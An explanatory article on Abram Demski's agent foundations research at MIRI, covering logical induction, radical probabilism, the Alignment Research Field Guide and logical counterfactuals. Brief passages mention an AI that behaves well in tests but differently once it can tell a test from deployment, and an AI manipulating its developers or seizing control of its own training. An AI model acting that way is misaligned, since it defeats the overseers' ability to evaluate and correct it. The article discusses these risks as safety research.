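# Abram Demski's research writing at MIRI: Radical Probabilism, logical counterfactuals and learning normativity

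## What was Demski trying to understand at MIRI, and how was the work done?

Abram Demski is an AI safety researcher who worked until mid-2024 on the agent foundations team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. Agent foundations is the search for precise concepts and theorems about how agents that are part of the world they act in can reason, choose and trust. Demski published most of this research as posts on two linked web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where other researchers replied in the comments. The best-known post is *Embedded Agency*, written with the mathematician Scott Garrabrant.

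Textbook theories of rational choice assume an agent that can consider every possible state of the world, knows everything its beliefs imply, and compares its actions as if from outside the world. Real agents, human or machine, are smaller than the world and cannot store a full model of it. They also lack the time to work out everything their beliefs imply, and they have to predict their own decisions. In his posts, Demski asks what good reasoning is for such agents. *Radical Probabilism* (2020) deals with how they should change their beliefs, a series on logical counterfactuals (2015 to 2021) with how they should judge actions they do not take, and the posts on learning normativity (from 2020) with how they could learn human values from feedback that is never fully reliable.

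### From MIRI to Resolution

MIRI says it focused on agent foundations research from 2013. Its staff page, *Our Team*, lists Demski as a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Southern California, with a background in cognitive architectures (designs for a whole mind) and an interest in how people reason half-formally about mathematics.

In 2024 MIRI announced in its newsletter that the team would leave at the end of June. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. The leadership considered redirecting the team, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's financial sponsorship, but decided against both. MIRI was by then campaigning for a halt to frontier AI development, and one reader asked why it would not sponsor research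 to do during the pause it wanted. A member of MIRI answered that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, but thought it was good that the field existed.

A little over a month after leaving MIRI, Demski opened an account on the crowdfunding site Patreon and announced in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the research would continue roughly as before, with most of the effort on "tiling", the question of when an agent that can modify itself will preserve chosen properties. Demski worked independently for a time, then became a research scientist at AFFINE, a group that runs seminars on the alignment of superintelligence. *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile by the training programme MATS, still gives that affiliation. In 2026 Demski moved to Resolution, a large nonprofit that pursues both theory and experiment and invests heavily in automating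 research. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen named Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni as fellow members of the team, which intends to carry on in the spirit of the old one.

### Beliefs as betting prices

Demski's posts start from a theory that treats probability as degree of belief. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 30% regards 30 cents as the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and would buy or sell the ticket at that price.

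Conditional probability is degree of belief on a supposition. Say this person expects a dark sky at dawn on 80% of rainy days and on 20% of dry ones. Out of 100 such days, 30 are rainy, and 24 of those begin dark; 70 are dry, and 14 of those begin dark. That makes 38 dark dawns, 24 of them before rain, so the probability of rain given a dark dawn is 24/38, or about 63%. Bayes' rule is the general form of the sum:

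P(rain | dark) = P(dark | rain) × P(rain) / P(dark) = 0.8 × 0.3 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

A Bayesian update consists in adopting that number. The person looks out at dawn, sees a dark sky, and moves from 30% to 63%.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the rules of probability with an argument from betting. Suppose someone gives rain a 30% chance and dry weather 60%, and will buy or sell tickets that pay $100 at matching prices of $30 and $60. A bookmaker buys both tickets for $90. One of them must win, so the person pays out $100 and loses $10 whatever the weather. If the person instead gives dry weather 80%, the bookmaker sells them both tickets for $110 and pays back $100. A set of bets that guarantees a loss, though the loser considers each bet fair, is called a Dutch book. The bookmaker can guarantee a profit in this way unless the two prices add up to $100.

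### Uncertainty about logic

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer running a known program whose output the reader cannot yet tell. The output might depend on a coin toss the reader did not see, in which case looking at the coin would settle it. Or the program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, and the reader has not done the calculation. This second kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty, and it can be resolved only by thinking, because there is nothing to look at.

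Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. Suppose the digit is a 7. That is a truth of mathematics, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Under the laws of probability, a statement must be at least as probable as anything it follows from. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the 7 as of 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation. The same problem arises with bets. A person who has not worked out the digit will sensibly price $1 tickets on "odd" and "even" at 50 cents each. A bookmaker who has worked it out can buy the winning ticket and gain 50 cents with certainty, so by the standard of Ramsey and de Finetti, anyone who does not already know all of mathematics is irrational.

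Demski was working on this problem before *Logical Induction* appeared. The paper uses his 2012 framework for assigning probabilities directly to sentences of logic. It also draws on a 2013 impossibility result by Will Sawin and Demski about claims of the form "every number has this property". Ideally, a reasoner would approach certainty in such a claim as it confirmed the claim for each number in turn. Sawin and Demski showed that no computable method can do this while also staying open-minded about whatever lacks a proof or disproof and meeting even a weak requirement of logical consistency in the long run. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues therefore gave up the requirement of approaching certainty about universal claims.

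### A market of traders

Their solution was to replace the all-knowing bookmaker with traders that have limited computing power. Every mathematical sentence has a share, worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price for each share, and these prices are its probabilities. A slow theorem-prover runs alongside the market and releases results as it proves them. The traders are all the betting strategies that a program can compute efficiently, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days elapsed. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded while its possible winnings grow without limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit.

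Among other things, this condition implies that the price of a conjecture in a logical inductor must settle down. If the price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at 40 and sell it at 60, gaining 20 cents each cycle without end. The full proof also has to bound the trader's losses. A trader who bought ten shares in the first cycle, a hundred in the second and a thousand in the third could lose an unlimited amount, and so would not count as exploiting the market. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore let their trader hold at most one share.

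The same kind of argument applies to the digits of pi. Suppose no efficient program can predict the late digits, and the market keeps pricing "the nth digit is a 7" at 15 cents. A trader who sells one share for each digit collects 15 cents per share and pays out $1 about one time in ten, for an average gain of 5 cents. The price has to fall to about 10 cents, and it does so before anyone has calculated those digits.

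Garrabrant and colleagues also showed that logical inductors exist, by building one. A program lists all the efficient traders and merges them into a single firm. For every k and b, the firm includes a copy of trader number k with a spending limit of b dollars, given weight 2^(−k−b). The weights shrink so quickly that the firm can never lose more than $2 in total. Each day the reasoner works out how the firm would trade at any prices, and posts prices at which the firm can gain next to nothing. Since the firm could exploit the market if any one trader could, this prevents every trader from exploiting it.

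In the limit, the prices settle on values that are logically consistent with one another, but at any given date they may be poor. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can calculate, for every provable sentence, a deadline after which its price will stay close to $1. Such a program would make it possible to find out whether any given sentence has a proof, by searching for one while checking whether the price is still too low after the deadline, and no program can do that in general. They call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and it also has no way of choosing which questions deserve thought.

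Logical induction still appeals to theorists. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey meant to recruit mathematicians, presents it as a way for one program to form graded confidence that another will cooperate with it before the first has found a proof either way. In *Radical Probabilism*, Demski drew on it to explain how beliefs change. Prices in a logical induction market can move because a trader has found a pattern, without any new observation of the world.

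### The Alignment Research Field Guide

Much of MIRI's theory began in small groups talking at a whiteboard, and the research team described its working habits in the *Alignment Research Field Guide* (2019). The team signed the guide collectively, and Demski posted it. The guide was meant for MIRIx groups, which were local groups of people outside MIRI whose basic expenses MIRI helped to pay. When it came out, groups in Irvine, Seattle and Vancouver were starting up or looking for members.

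The guide opens by applying decision theory to its readers. Each reader is probably one of dozens or hundreds of similar people who will reason in a similar way about whether to read on and whether to found a group. So the authors suggest choosing as though one were setting a policy for all of them, and then asking what that policy implies for one's own case. They return to this idea near the end, where they advise that a member who wants contact between groups and is waiting for others to arrange it should assume that many others are waiting too.

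A second preamble explains why MIRI wanted outside groups to work on alignment. It uses the analogy of moving a solid iron cube one metre on a side, which weighs about 16,000 pounds. If one person can lift 100 pounds, some 150 friends ought to be able to move it, but only about ten can stand around it. MIRI feared being a similar bottleneck, and hoped that more groups would give more people a way to work on the problem.

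The guide then gives contrarian advice on research itself. Newcomers tend to believe that they must learn what others have found before they can contribute. The authors object that there is always more to learn, so people put off original thinking indefinitely. They suggest starting with a list of what you do not know how to do or feel confused about. Anyone with an empty list should declare the whole problem solved and explain the solution until they get stuck. The next step is to pick the question that seems most interesting, whatever its standing in the field, and write out everything that might bear on it without worrying whether it is true. The researcher then sharpens the claims until each is definitely true or false, and works on the simplest case that is still confusing. Any mathematical result that comes out of this should be written up properly. Reading is fine where a question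 calls for it. According to the authors, much of the progress at MIRI came about in roughly this way, so the guide is also a fair record of method. Not everyone was persuaded by its suspicion of reading. In December 2019, someone who linked to the guide in a forum post asked when "don't look at existing research" is good advice.

The practical advice is more conventional. A founder should do research with one or two people before holding a larger meeting, which should add three to six newcomers, not twenty or thirty. The meeting starts by electing a president, mainly so that somebody has the authority to set an agenda. Small groups then talk for 45 minutes, report back, take a break and start again. The authors are very firm that organisers should work out what a 15% improvement in the group's thinking and mood would be worth, and spend that amount on snacks.

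The authors describe two roles in these conversations. At any moment, one person, the transmitter, tries to get an idea across, and another, the receiver, tries to understand it. The receiver restates the idea in different words, turns it into formal statements on the whiteboard, and looks for two readings of it and asks which is meant. Nobody criticizes the idea until there is a definite proposal, and then anyone may attack it. The transmitter may say things that are plainly wrong as long as there is an intuition behind them. Everyone else listens, watches for misunderstandings between the two, and speaks for less than a tenth of the time.

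The remaining advice is about keeping a group together. Attending a meeting should not make someone a member, and a known person should be able to turn people away without giving reasons. Demands on members should grow with their standing, as in a martial arts school where a yellow belt takes charge of white belts. Fewer than half of meetings, and ideally fewer than a third, should centre on existing material. The authors call their models of group life "true in spirit but false in detail", and they cite no evidence beyond their own experience.

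By 2022 MIRI's older research guide, in a copy kept by Longterm Wiki's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence*, directed newcomers to the Field Guide first. AI Alignment Forum's *Community* page still lists it as a resource. One reviewer on LessWrong called it a great tutorial on running a research group and regretted only that it seemed to be written just for alignment researchers. In 2026 AFFINE ran a month-long seminar for thirty participants, with Demski as one of the mentors. Participants signed up to explain topics to one another, and the organisers concluded that the most valuable activity was standing around a whiteboard and thinking. They do not credit the guide, though they use its word "transmitting". Nobody seems to have checked whether groups that followed the guide's advice did better research than others.

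### The objection that nobody can test it

Altair (2025), who works in the field, defended in *Agent foundations* the use of curiosity and proof in research meant to make real machines safe. Altair spends working days reading mathematics books, thinking hard and attempting proofs, and has never felt that the work needed an experiment. The powerful agents in question do not exist, building one to study would be far too dangerous, and current models do not, in Altair's view, display the phenomenon. Altair cites computability theory as a precedent. Alan Turing's 1936 paper probably did not depend on experiments, and people designed the first fully general programming languages before they had built machines to run them.

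An anonymous commenter on the essay saw little reason to trust a theory of agency about the first dangerous AI systems if it had no bearing on humans or on existing AI models, which pursue goals to some degree and cost little to test. The commenter added that how closely real minds resemble the theory's agents is an empirical question, and that the famous cases of elegant mathematics that later proved useful are a biased sample, because nobody tells stories about the rest. The commenter also noted that a proof that an algorithm is efficient can be worthless in practice if the hidden constants are enormous. A similar objection applies to logical induction, because there is no computable bound on how long its guarantees take to hold.

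Another commenter, aysja, answered that much scientific progress began with conceptual work, from Galileo's idea of instantaneous velocity to Einstein's thought experiments on simultaneity, and that most experiments lead nowhere too. The critic replied that those ideas lasted because people went on to test them. The critic's view fits the history better, since scientists have found good concepts through pure thought but have usually needed measurement to tell them from bad ones.

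Demski's own case, given in the profile by MATS, does not depend on that history. Demski holds that a safety technique is only as good as the argument that it is safe, and that any such argument contains assumptions someone has to track. We can learn about tomorrow's system from an experiment on today's only if the observed pattern carries over. It generally does with bridges, but intelligent agents can break a pattern, often deliberately. A system that has behaved well in a thousand tests may behave differently once it can tell a test from real use, and another thousand tests of the same kind would not reveal this. Something other than data has to justify expecting the pattern to hold, and Demski thinks this requires an account of when one agent can trust another, which is still missing. This is the best reply to the objection because it makes theory necessary without making experiments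 pointless. Demski also has a second, more speculative line of work, guessing what advice the theory will eventually give and looking for machine learning research to do now on that basis. The reply leaves open whether the theory produced so far is the right one. Gillen goes further and concedes that the new team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and ranks efforts to delay it above technical research.

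When researchers can run few experiments, they rely mainly on colleagues to spot bad definitions, and secrecy leaves them with far fewer colleagues who can do this. Demski left MIRI feeling "somewhat burned-out" about highly secretive work. *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* says the team assumed that something would happen if it found a good enough result, but it was unclear to Demski what that would be. Demski also believed that secret research was significantly slower because it lacked the feedback loops of public research, though some people at MIRI disagreed. Demski planned to share everything except work on dangerous AI capabilities, on the forums and perhaps in academic papers, and had begun to open some research calls to anyone who wanted to listen.

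## When may a rational agent change its mind without following Bayes' rule?

Under Bayes' rule, the person who gave rain a 30% chance and then sees a dark sky at dawn should raise that to 63%. In *Radical Probabilism*, published in August 2020, Demski argued that a rational agent may also change its beliefs in other ways. Demski had already tried to draw practical lessons from logical induction in "Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation", but felt that few readers had understood the point. The new post explained it through the work of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who had reached a similar position decades earlier, apparently without any interest in logical uncertainty or limited computing power.

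Jeffrey called his own view radical probabilism and the orthodox one dogmatic probabilism. Demski breaks the orthodox view into five assumptions:

1. Dynamic belief: an agent has different beliefs at different times.
2. Static rationality: at any one time, its beliefs obey the laws of probability.
3. Empiricism: only observations give it reason to change them.
4. Dogmatism of perception: once it has observed something, it gives that thing a probability of 100%.
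5. Rigidity: observing a proposition leaves all probabilities conditional on that proposition as they were.

Together, these assumptions require Bayesian updating. Under dogmatism of perception, an agent that sees a dark sky assigns it a probability of 100%. Under rigidity, the probability of rain given a dark sky stays at 63%. The laws of probability then require the agent to assign rain a probability of 63%. Under empiricism, beliefs change only in this way.

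Jeffrey keeps dynamic belief and static rationality and drops the other three requirements. Demski replaces those three with the single requirement that no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against the agent. This allows almost any single change of belief, except raising a probability from zero. Logical induction loosens even static rationality, since its prices are consistent only in the limit.

### What the bookmaker has to know

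Philosophers have a well-known Dutch book against people who plan to depart from Bayes' rule, so Jeffrey's one remaining requirement may seem to bring the rule back. Suppose our person plans to give rain a probability of only 50% after a dark dawn. The night before, a bookmaker sells them a ticket for 63 cents that pays $1 if it rains, with a full refund if the dawn is bright. The bookmaker also sells them, for 5 cents, a ticket that pays 13 cents if the dawn is dark. Both prices are fair by the person's own beliefs, which include a 38% chance of a dark dawn. If the dawn is bright, they get their 63 cents back but lose the 5 cents they paid for the second ticket. If it is dark, they collect 13 cents and sell the rain ticket back to the bookmaker for 50 cents, which they now consider a fair price, so they again lose 5 cents overall.

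The trick works only if the bookmaker knows the night before that the person will end up below 63%. Had the person moved to 75%, the bookmaker would have had to buy back for 75 cents a ticket sold for 63. Demski doesn't see losing money to someone who knows more than you do as a sign of irrationality. The argument therefore shows only that if you know how you are going to update, you should update by Bayes' rule. If observations can also be uncertain, it shows only that a planned update should be rigid.

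People have plans for some surprises. Demski's example is someone who would conclude they were hallucinating if they saw a UFO land in the yard. But someone shown a convincing proof that P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false, might not know what to think until they had studied it. Demski uses the term "fluid updates" for changes of belief that break rigidity and that the agent could not have planned.

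Demski argues that an agent can know exactly what rule it follows and still be unable to predict its own updates, because it cannot anticipate the result of a long computation before finishing it. This answers the objection, which an AI designer might raise, that an AI's updates must be rigid because its program fixes them and so makes them predictable. For example, a reasoner might apply a quick test to a large number, become nearly sure that it is prime, and need to adjust its other beliefs, all without observing anything in the outside world. Demski admits to having little interest in radical probabilism apart from this motive, and is surprised that Jeffrey arrived at the view without it.

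### Updating on something you are not sure of

Jeffrey's own examples involve perception. Someone sees a piece of cloth in dim light and becomes 80% confident that it is red. A dogmatic probabilist will say that the 80% must come from some observation the viewer is certain of. In a dialogue Demski imagines, Jeffrey asks what that observation is. The viewer has no detailed knowledge of the photons. The retina processes the activity of its rods and cones before sending anything to the brain, and the optic nerve then adds noise. The viewer couldn't be 100% sure of the signal at any stage.

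Jeffrey's rule for such cases keeps rigidity but lets the probability of A move to any value c:

P_new(B) = c × P(B | A) + (1 − c) × P(B | ¬A)

Suppose the weather-watcher peers through a curtain and is 70% sure that the dawn is dark. Rain has a probability of 63% given a dark dawn and about 10% given a bright one, so the new probability of rain is 0.7 × 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.10, or 47%. If the watcher were 100% sure that the dawn was dark, the formula would reduce to Bayes' rule. Logicians still build on this formula. *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (2026), for example, cites two versions of it for a logic with four truth values.

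Under Jeffrey's rule, the order of updates can change the final beliefs, which Demski shows with two correlated propositions. A and B each have a probability of 50%, and they tend to be true or false together. An agent moves B to 60% and then moves A to 60%. The first step multiplies the two cases where B is true by 60/50 and the other two by 40/50, which gives 36% for both true, 24% for B alone, 16% for A alone and 24% for neither. This already raises A to 52%, so moving it to 60% takes a smaller adjustment than B received. B ends up more probable than A, and the reverse happens if the agent updates A first.

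| | Start | Jeffrey: B, then A | Jeffrey: A, then B | 60:40 evidence on each, either order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30% | 41.5% | 41.5% | 43% |
| B only | 20% | 20% | 18.5% | 19% |
| A only | 20% | 18.5% | 20% | 19% |
| Neither | 30% | 20% | 20% | 19% |

Jeffrey thought this was a fault. The last column shows a remedy that he and the computer scientist Judea Pearl both recommended, which Demski calls virtual evidence. The agent specifies how strongly the evidence favors a proposition, without specifying the final probability. If the evidence favors B by 60:40, the agent multiplies the probability of each case where B is true by 0.6 and the probability of each other case by 0.4, then rescales them all to add up to 100%. It does the same for A. The order of the two updates doesn't matter, because multiplication gives the same result in any order.

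This is useful for combining expert opinions. Suppose you wonder whether humans or ancient aliens made an artefact, and your prior odds are 3:1 in favour of humans. A metallurgist runs tests and reports an 80% chance of such results if the object is from Earth and 20% if it is not, a ratio of 4:1. An anthropologist looks at the style and judges a human origin half as likely as an alien one, or 1:2. If the two judgements are independent of each other and of what you already knew, you multiply 3:1 by 4:1 and by 1:2 to get 12:2, or 6:1. Your probability of a human origin rises from 75% to about 86% without your learning what the experts saw. Asking the metallurgist for a ratio also keeps out the metallurgist's prior opinion about aliens, which is probably no better than yours. The anthropologist may well have a better prior than you do, and Demski suggests that it might be wiser to adopt the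 anthropologist's final probability and then apply the metallurgist's ratio to it.

Demski recommends the same habit in conversation. If you assert something and a friend replies that they already thought so for unrelated reasons, their agreement is new evidence for your claim. But if you have just persuaded them, their agreement tells you little except that they checked your argument and found no flaw.

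Any change of belief can be written as virtual evidence, provided that it raises nothing from zero and the agent divides the possibilities finely enough. Demski therefore says that every update is a Bayesian update "with the right virtual evidence". But the agent need not have used Bayes' rule to reach its new beliefs. In an ordinary Bayesian update, the agent calculates them from how probable the evidence was under each hypothesis. In a fluid update, it reaches them by some other means, and anyone can then calculate the likelihood ratios that would have produced them. The philosopher Richard Bradley, whom Demski recommends, describes another rule, Adams conditioning, and offers a case in which neither it nor Bayes' rule nor Jeffrey's seems to give the right answer.

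### Constraints on a sequence of beliefs

If nearly any single change of belief is permitted, the constraints on a rational agent have to apply to the whole sequence of changes. Demski derives several of these constraints from betting arguments, but the constraints are not equally well supported.

Conservation of expected evidence is the firmest. It requires your present belief to equal the average of what you expect to believe later:

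P_now(X) = E_now[P_later(X)]

Suppose you price a $1 ticket on X at 60 cents but expect to price it at 50 cents, on average, next week. A bookmaker sells you the ticket for 60 cents. The bookmaker also pays you 50 cents for a promise to pay whatever your price for the ticket is next week. Next week you pay that price, and the bookmaker buys back the ticket for the same amount. Those two payments cancel, so you have lost 10 cents. One reader objected that this bookmaker, too, seemed to know how you would update. Demski replied that the bookmaker needs to know only your current expectation, and that bookmakers in these arguments always know your current beliefs.

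Demski also suggests, with less confidence, that an agent should follow Bayes' rule on average. After a dark dawn, the person's probability may be 50% or 75%, but beforehand they should expect it to be 63% on average. This suggestion may need extra conditions that the post does not state.

Convergence means that beliefs must eventually settle down. The argument for it is the one about prices that swing forever between 40 and 60 cents, and Demski stresses that Bayesians have no such guarantee. Suppose a Bayesian is tossing a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads one time in three or two times in three, and starts out thinking them equally likely. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the heads-biased hypothesis and each tail halves them, so the odds depend only on the lead of heads over tails. With a fair coin, that lead returns to zero infinitely often. Each time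 it does, the Bayesian's belief in the heads-biased hypothesis returns to 50%, and the next toss moves it to 33% or 67%. The lead also grows arbitrarily large in both directions. When heads are ten ahead, the Bayesian is 99.9% sure that the coin favours heads, and later will be just as sure that it favours tails. The Bayesian would have predicted the tosses better by staying at 50%.

A Bayesian can reply that the fair coin should have been among the hypotheses. Demski's Jeffrey answers that the real world is never among them, because it is too big for anyone living in it to model in full. For example, two agents playing rock-paper-scissors cannot both predict each other perfectly. The Bayesian then makes a weaker claim, that beliefs will settle on the best available hypothesis, and proposes a prior that can learn any bias. Jeffrey responds with a coin that lands heads 5 times, tails 25 times,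 heads 125 times and so on. The share of heads swings between roughly one sixth and five sixths forever, so no single bias is best. The Bayesian can add that pattern to the hypotheses too, and Demski is unsure who would win if they kept going. There is a theorem that no computable prior can guarantee convergence when the observations are rich enough, but Demski warns that it has many caveats. It may not apply to Solomonoff induction, an idealised and uncomputable method that considers every possible program as a hypothesis.

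One reader asked whether the problem would vanish if the coin's true chance of heads were 0.500001. The Bayesian would then settle after a very long time, but it would be nearly certain that heads comes up two times in three. Demski was mainly worried about adversaries who choose what evidence to reveal, and about mathematics, where even an ordinary stream of proofs can keep pushing a Bayesian's probabilities up and down.

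Another reader asked why the convergence bookmaker should count, since someone who buys at 40 cents hoping to sell at 60 may be left with a worthless ticket if the price never recovers. Demski agreed that this matters. Logical induction allows traders to take that risk, but the argument fails if bookmakers must be certain of a profit, as is traditional. Demski referred the reader to a different proof by the mathematician Sandy Zabell.

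Demski's contrast with Bayesians depends more on the choice of formalisation than he acknowledges in the post. By a standard theorem, if an agent's probability for a claim obeys conservation of expected evidence, the agent must assign probability one to that probability eventually settling. The Bayesian with the two-hypothesis coin already meets this standard, because it gave probability zero to the sequences on which its beliefs never settle. The stronger guarantee, that beliefs will settle even in a world the agent had ruled out, requires the risk-taking traders of logical induction.

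Calibration also depends on them. If events happen 90% of the time when an agent says 80%, a bookmaker can pay the agent 85 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and gain 5 cents on average. The bookmaker might still lose on a bad run. Demski is unsure whether calibration holds in other versions of radical probabilism. Bayes' rule does not guarantee calibration, which Demski finds odd because many of the rule's advocates keep calibration charts of their own predictions.

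The last constraint is trust in one's own future reasoning:

P_now(X | P_later(X) = y) = y

If you learned what you were going to believe later, you would believe it now. This principle holds in a version of radical probabilism by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, as long as the future belief has some chance of occurring. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that the principle is too strong in certain cases, and logical inductors satisfy a weaker form.

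Demski appeals to self-trust to answer the worry that radical probabilism permits nonsensical belief changes. An agent can accept that it does not know what it will conclude tomorrow and still refuse a psychedelic pill that would rewrite its beliefs, because it trusts a "virtuous epistemic process" and the pill is not part of one. When a reader asked how this follows from the axioms, Demski conceded that it does not, and called it a sensible interpretation of them that needs much more development. In the same thread, someone pointed out that a logical inductor comes to trust itself as a mathematical object, and need not trust the beliefs its computer produces after being hit by a cosmic ray. This makes the distinction between thinking further and going wrong precise for an algorithm with a written definition. Demski acknowledges that humans have no such definition of their own thinking, so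 the distinction is not yet precise for them.

### Could a Bayesian simply update on the message?

In the longest exchange under the post, a self-described working Bayesian argued that Demski was attacking a straw man. The commenter said an agent can be certain that its inference algorithm received a message about the cloth without being certain that the cloth is red, and can allow for faulty eyes and nerves when judging how much weight to give the message. The commenter then used Pearl's example of a neighbour who telephones to say that your burglar alarm is ringing. Pearl treats the call as virtual evidence about the alarm. The commenter treated it as an ordinary event, estimated how likely it was with and without a ringing alarm, and got the same answer.

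Demski first replied that the agent's model must then include everything that could distort a message. Bayesian guarantees of good learning generally assume realizability, which means that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. In practice, this requires the world to be smaller than the agent's model of it. The commenter found this argument convincing. Demski in turn granted that Solomonoff induction predicts almost as well as any computable method even when realizability fails, so a Bayesian may still predict well without convergence.

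Demski's real disagreement was about reasoning. A logical inductor's new beliefs are prices that balance the pressures from its traders. Until it has calculated those prices, there is no event whose likelihood it could look up. It cannot treat the traders' pressures as the evidence, because more than one set of prices may balance them. It could update only on the new prices, which are already the beliefs the update was meant to produce. Demski called examples such as telephone calls "merely illustrative" and was surprised that they had ever convinced a philosopher. He seems right, because treating an outside signal as an event works well enough, so the case for radical probabilism rests on changes of mind that come from thinking.

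The same commenter said that a working Bayesian needs a practical rule for updating and could not find one in the post. Demski had no good answer, beyond saying that logical induction supplies a rule but that nobody had yet made it simple or usable. Demski had also hoped that the new view would yield a revised information theory or a counterpart to Bayesian networks (the diagrams statisticians use to organise many related probabilities), but admits at the start of the post to having neither.

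"Radical Probabilism" mostly advises noticing what careful people already do. They lower a probability because they have been overconfident in similar cases, or because arguments like the one they have just made tend to be wrong. They grow suspicious of a hypothesis after a run of surprises, even with no better one in mind. Demski also quotes Yudkowsky on finding evidence of 10 billion to one for something with a prior probability of 10^(−100). Bayes' rule raises the probability only to 10^(−90), but Yudkowsky would conclude that the original number was a mistake. One reader suggested that a Bayesian could cover such cases by keeping some probability on "my assumptions are wrong". The reader calculated that, with a coin much like Jeffrey's, this would reveal the problem after about 31 tosses, but the method worked because the reader knew which assumption to test.

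### How others have used it

LessWrong's moderators curated the post, and one of them wished they could curate it two or three times. A summary planned for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, called it the best fairly simple explanation of a theory of rationality for agents smaller than their environment. In the forum's review of posts from 2020, Ben Pace gave it +4 and thought it might deserve +9 on rereading.

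In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo divides Bayesianism into five claims and says radical probabilism accepts all but the last, that beliefs change by applying Bayes' rule to new evidence. Ngo describes convergence as the only remaining constraint, but this omits conservation of expected evidence, the best supported of the constraints. Ngo objects to the first claim, that we should reason about propositions that are either true or false. For example, "The Earth is a sphere" is nearly true, yet it implies that there are no mountains. Ngo would rather ask how close a whole model is to the truth, and argues that most scientific work consists of building models, which Bayesianism does almost nothing to help with. This criticism applies equally to Jeffrey, who changed the rules for updating probabilities but still assigned them to propositions.

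Orthodox Bayesians treat predictions as something an agent makes and evidence as something the world supplies. In February 2025 Demski extended the earlier idea by proposing a single word, "judgement", for both. In a betting market, the official who settles a bet behaves like a trader with unlimited money who buys every share of the true answer at $1. We can also imagine officials who have limited money or who push a price only part of the way. Demski thinks philosophical intuitions work like this. They count as evidence for or against a theory, but a good enough theory can overturn them. A commenter objected that in mathematics proofs eventually correct the market, while in philosophy there might be nothing to correct it except the intuitions people started with, so people who started with different ones would never agree.

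In *Legitimate Deliberation*, from November 2025, Demski returned to the question of which future beliefs deserve trust. Even the weaker self-trust of logical inductors is unrealistic for people, who forget what they had for lunch and sometimes get drunk. Complete self-trust seems attractive at first for an AI that its developers keep retraining. If the AI foresaw that they would train it tomorrow to believe that it should have shut down today, it would shut down today. But it would also trust beliefs it had obtained by manipulating the developers or seizing control of its own training. Demski therefore wants an AI to trust its future beliefs only to the extent that it expects to reach them legitimately, and lists dozens of possible marks of legitimate reasoning, from logical validity to having given people a chance to object. Demski hopes that an AI with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy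 would help people improve it. One commenter doubted this, because people hold conflicting ideas of legitimacy and might reach different conclusions depending on which idea they started with. Demski also acknowledges that an AI that rules out many ways of manipulating people but misses a few could still be catastrophic.

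## How should an agent judge the actions it does not take?

Even an agent with good beliefs has to ask what would happen if it took each of its options before it can choose one. This question is odd when the agent is a computer program, because a program with a given input has only one possible output. If that output is "left", then asking "what if I went right?" supposes that a calculation has a different answer from the one it has, which is as impossible as 7 + 5 making 13. Researchers call a statement about such a case a logical counterfactual. Ordinary logic can't be used to evaluate these statements, because everything follows from a contradiction.

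The standard example is an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own source code, searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, and acts on what it finds. Suppose it found a proof that "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". It would take the $5, which would make the first half of the claim true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can therefore prove that if the claim is provable, it is true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, whenever a formal system can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself. So the agent may find the proof, take the $5 and never discover its mistake.

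One patch is the chicken rule, which makes the agent immediately take any action it proves it will not take. If its logic is sound, the agent will never find such a proof and so stays uncertain about what it will do, but it still needs a way to compare its options.

Philosophers mostly discuss two ways to judge an action. Under evidential decision theory, the agent asks how well it would expect to do on learning that it had taken the action. Under causal decision theory, it asks how well it would do if it took the action and everything the action doesn't cause stayed the same. The two theories recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem. In the version Demski uses in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), a small box holds $1, and a big box holds $10 if a perfect predictor has foreseen that the agent will take only the big one. An evidential agent expects $10 from taking only the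 big box and $1 from taking both. A causal agent reasons that the money is already in the big box or not, so taking both always yields $1 more.

### Paying up on a bet about pi

Early on, Demski asked which counterfactuals an agent would choose to have. In *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification* (2015), an agent named Sandy bets with a being called Omega on digits far into pi. Omega can't predict the digits, but it can predict whether Sandy will pay. It has no way to collect a debt, so it offers favourable odds only to people who will pay.

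Sandy makes the choice she would have wanted to commit to before she knew the outcome. If the bet is on a coin toss, she pays when she loses. If it is on a digit of pi, then once she has worked out the digit, she can see that winning was logically impossible. She leaves that case out of her calculation, sees only a loss, and refuses to pay. Omega foresees this and never offers her the bet, so Sandy would rather be an agent that keeps counting the impossible case.

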